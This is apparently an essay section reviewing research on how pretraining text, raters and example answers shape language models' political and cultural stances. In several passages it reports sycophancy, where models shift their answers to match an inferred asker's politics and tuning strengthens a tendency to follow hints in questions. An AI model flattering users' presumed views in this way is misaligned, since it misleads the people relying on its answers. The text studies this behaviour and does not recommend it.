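The site's authors and the raters both affect the answer under weak pressure, but under strong pressure the raters almost entirely determine it, even if they disagree with one another. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that this kind of training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference in the model. If 55 percent of raters prefer the answer favouring stricter rules, the difference in reward is only 0.2, but with β at 10 the model would give that answer 91 percent of the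 time.

### Who supplies the examples and judgements

Developers used to publish a fair amount about their raters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies and found demographic details about raters for two early projects. These were OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that used about 40 contractors, and Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

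| | OpenAI's contractors | Anthropic's crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States | All in the United States |
| Gender | About equal numbers of men and women | About equal numbers of men and women |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Undergraduate or master's degree | 90% | Over 70% |

These raters were about as well educated as the people who write Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, but a much smaller share of them were men. Either account could therefore explain why an assistant resembles graduates. A resemblance to men would have favoured the pretraining authors as the source, but the assistants that Wightman and colleagues tested in 2026 showed none. This slightly supports the rival account, although raters from 2022 may have little in common with those who worked on the 2026 models.

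To train InstructGPT, OpenAI chose contractors partly for how well they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and which answers were better. The researchers acknowledged that the model was aligned with their own preferences and those of a particular group of people, not with human values in general. Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers decide what counted as helpful or harmless.

All the developers in the survey aim for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and they usually decide for themselves what these mean. Some also publish more specific aims. Google's guidelines for Gemini 1.5, for example, call for politically neutral answers and for content grounded in authoritative consensus. Applying that guideline, like applying Wikipedia's neutrality rule, requires someone to decide which sources are authoritative.

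Post-training has also used the heavily weighted sources. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on data from crowd workers. The comparisons used community votes as a sign of quality, so Redditors who upvoted an answer were in effect among the first raters.

OpenAI has published no comparable details about its raters since InstructGPT, and Anthropic says only that it works with several data platforms. Developers now use models instead of people for much of the writing and rating. People wrote the first 175 examples for Alpaca, a popular set of example answers from 2023, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the rest of its 52,000. WildChat, which Ettinger and colleagues used in Olmo 3's quality filter, pairs real users' questions with answers from OpenAI's models. A developer who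 trains on either set passes on some of the habits that OpenAI's contractors and researchers gave those models.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used its tuned Qwen2 models to filter pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. The Qwen2.5 base model therefore can't show what human-written text alone would produce.

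### When a model acquires its stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training to see when their stances changed. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) separately on WildChat and Alpaca, and saved copies of each model during training.

Their test had 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. The questions came from a collection that people in 75 countries had helped to write. Each saved copy answered every question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities and calculated

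drift = average probability of a stance after training − average probability before

Fine-tuning changed stances quickly. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral responses rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat, coming close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. With Alpaca, the same base model's neutral share rose by only 1 point, while its supportive share rose by 15. The datasets differ in the same way, since 72 percent of WildChat's examples related to the test topics were neutral, while 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive.

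Because the base model was identical in both cases, this is strong evidence that example answers can set a model's stances. It is weaker evidence about how fast that happens, because WildChat is more than five times the size of Alpaca, so 9 percent of its training still amounts to about 69,000 examples. Much of what the model learned from WildChat was ChatGPT's habit of not taking sides, which is a stated value of a sort but is little evidence of anyone's views on immigration.

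The researchers then applied three preference methods, using two popular datasets of paired answers. They describe the further drift as minimal, and their graphs for abortion support this. With one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, however, the neutral share fell every time across three topics and all three methods, by between 5 and 24 points. The largest fall was on climate change, where support rose by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. It would be safer to describe the drift as smaller than the effect of WildChat.

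Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference training had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always marked the same side as preferred. When the supporting answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, a variant called SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO, the classic method with a reward model, left it unchanged. When the opposing answers were marked as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition.

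Preference training can change a model's stances a great deal if the two responses in each pair express different values, but its effect depends on where the model starts. The formula for the ideal result predicts this because it includes the model's odds from before preference training. We can't determine from the same study how much the base model contributes, because the researchers deliberately left pretraining out.

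### Comparing base models with their tuned versions

An early comparison seemed to show that models develop a political lean only after pretraining. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests, ten times each, in the winter of 2023–24. They averaged −3.7 on economics and −4.2 on social questions on the Political Compass Test, both left of centre. Most of the other tests also placed them on the left, but the Nolan Test placed most of them in the centre.

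Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored near the centre, and so did a simulated test-taker that answered at random. About 42 percent of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11 percent of the chatbots'. Even the usable ones were hard to interpret. On a sample of base-model responses, the test answers assigned by software matched Rozado's own reading only 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the chatbots. He called the base-model results inconclusive, which people can easily overlook when they cite the study as proof that base models are neutral.

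Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, returned to the question with methods that don't require models to choose an answer. He compared models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had GPT-4o mini classify the politics of their policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. On all three measures, base models leaned mildly left and chatbots leaned further left. Only the questionnaires still put base models in the centre. Incoherent text from base models pulls their averages towards zero, so they may lean further left than they appear to, and some of the apparent shift in tuned models may just reflect better measurement.

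Ceron and colleagues found that the base and tuned versions of Olmo 3 leaned the same way on the eight policy issues they tested, though the base version's leaning was not statistically significant on two of them. On five issues, including welfare and immigration, the example answers used for tuning expressed a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data. This is consistent with the example answers' more lopsided ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents.

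The researchers conclude that the model already matches the data by the end of pretraining, since the correlation barely rose after fine-tuning. That conclusion is reasonable for the direction of the stances, but the correlation doesn't measure their strength.

Tuning doesn't always increase the lean. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the bias score rose from 12.8 to 28.7 between the base and tuned versions of one model, but only from 9.2 to 9.4 for another. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a tuned model wrote balanced answers although partisan distinctions remained in its internal activity. It attributes the left lean in other studies to forcing models to choose an answer. That may explain some questionnaire results, but not the lean Rozado measured in free text.

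### How a range of views becomes one default

A tuned model could favour one view and still be able to express others. To separate preference from ability, Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models towards one side of a disagreement. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with one action for either end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six dimensions, making 12 runs per model. They kept all the questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the rest.

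Models fine-tuned on example answers chose the side they were trained toward on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The researchers call this default collapse. It happened even when the base model had favored the other side, and it extended to questions about work and family and to answers in the models' own words.

The models also lost the ability to argue for the other side on request. At first they could follow an instruction to answer as, say, a collectivist would. By the end of training, the Llama model almost never managed to follow both sides' instructions on the same question. It could hardly tell which answer belonged to which side, either. The researchers then trained it briefly on that recognition task alone, and its success at both tasks rose above 90 percent, while its default answer mostly stayed the same. The other view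 had evidently become hard to reach but hadn't been erased. (The recognition and steering prompts were worded alike, so the recovery may owe something to practice with the format.)

The researchers warn against generalizing from this experiment to commercial assistants, whose training is much more varied. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that these assistants keep more of their range of views. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left when the prompt gave no clue about who was asking. When the asker was a conservative Republican, they shifted right, by eight times as much as they shifted in the other direction. The models that leaned furthest left moved the most. A survey that gives no context therefore records only their usual answer, which is one of several they can give.

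Narrowing also affects nonpolitical subjects. Springer and colleagues had base and tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models write stories, and measured how much the settings, names and genres varied. Variety increased with model size among base models but generally decreased with size among tuned ones. In the researchers' own training runs, adding more example answers reduced variety further. If opinions follow the same pattern, the largest models learn the widest range of outlooks in pretraining but express the narrowest range after tuning.

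### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps leanings from its pretraining, which complicates the rival account's treatment of raters' judgements as a separate source of values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and looked at how each model scored every possible one-word answer. Of two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences, the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to versions of "freedom".

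Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and ability, while Gemma-based ones gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships. This pattern held across 54 versions of the prompt. The researchers found the same difference in the base models, before any post-training.

They then trained reward models on identical preference data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during training and was small after roughly 100,000 pairs of answers, but the gap between Qwen and the other two remained. A large gap between two reward models from another team remained after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

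This is the best evidence that pretraining's influence on values persists through the stage meant to impose the raters' preferences, but it has limits. The reward models the researchers trained started from tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so the companies' earlier post-training may account for part of the gap. One-word answers are also very different from opinions on policy. And since neither Meta nor Google publishes its training mixture, outsiders can't tell whether the preference for "freedom" comes from Reddit, code or something else.

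### How both accounts can hold

The evidence makes sense if pretraining gives a model a range of views and a mild initial lean, and post-training selects from that range. The formula for preference training multiplies the old odds of an answer by a factor that reflects raters' preferences. This account would explain why tuned models usually lean the same way as their base models but further, and why they can still answer differently depending on who asks. It also fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training refines one character out of many.

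Something similar happens with sycophancy, the habit of going along with hints in a question. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* finds that base models almost never change an answer because of these hints, though they have a faint internal trace of this tendency. Tuning makes the trace three to five times as strong. This shows that a tendency can be present before it has much effect on behaviour, although the study concerns hints rather than politics and its evidence on internal traces comes from one line of models.

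Some findings fit less well with the idea that pretraining supplied the direction of the lean, which should make it hard to reverse. Dierking and colleagues reversed it easily, and Bhatia and colleagues got different stances from one base model by changing the examples. The direction of the base model's lean may survive in commercial assistants only because companies' post-training happens to push the same way. The companies might all use well-educated raters, similar written aims or text from the same earlier models. Rozado considered whether ChatGPT's answers had spread its lean to other chatbots, but thought it would be surprising if this explained the lean of all 24.

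xAI's Grok is a partial exception to the shared lean. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which scores models from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero, and its scores varied nearly four times as much as most other models' did. If xAI pretrained Grok on much the same web text as its competitors, this result suggests that a developer's later choices can cancel the usual lean. But xAI may have used different text, so the comparison can't separate the two stages.

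The combined reading also does not explain why the base and tuned models in OpinionQA resembled different groups. Tuning could have caused the difference by selecting from a range of views, but the base models' near-random answers could also have caused it.

Measuring how much each stage contributes would require training several base models on several sets of post-training data, in every combination. Bhatia and colleagues used a small version of this design, with four base models and two sets of example answers, so their results could show how much of the variation in final stances is associated with the base model and how much with the examples. The results couldn't isolate the influence of Wikipedia's editors or Reddit's users, because the base models differ in many other ways.
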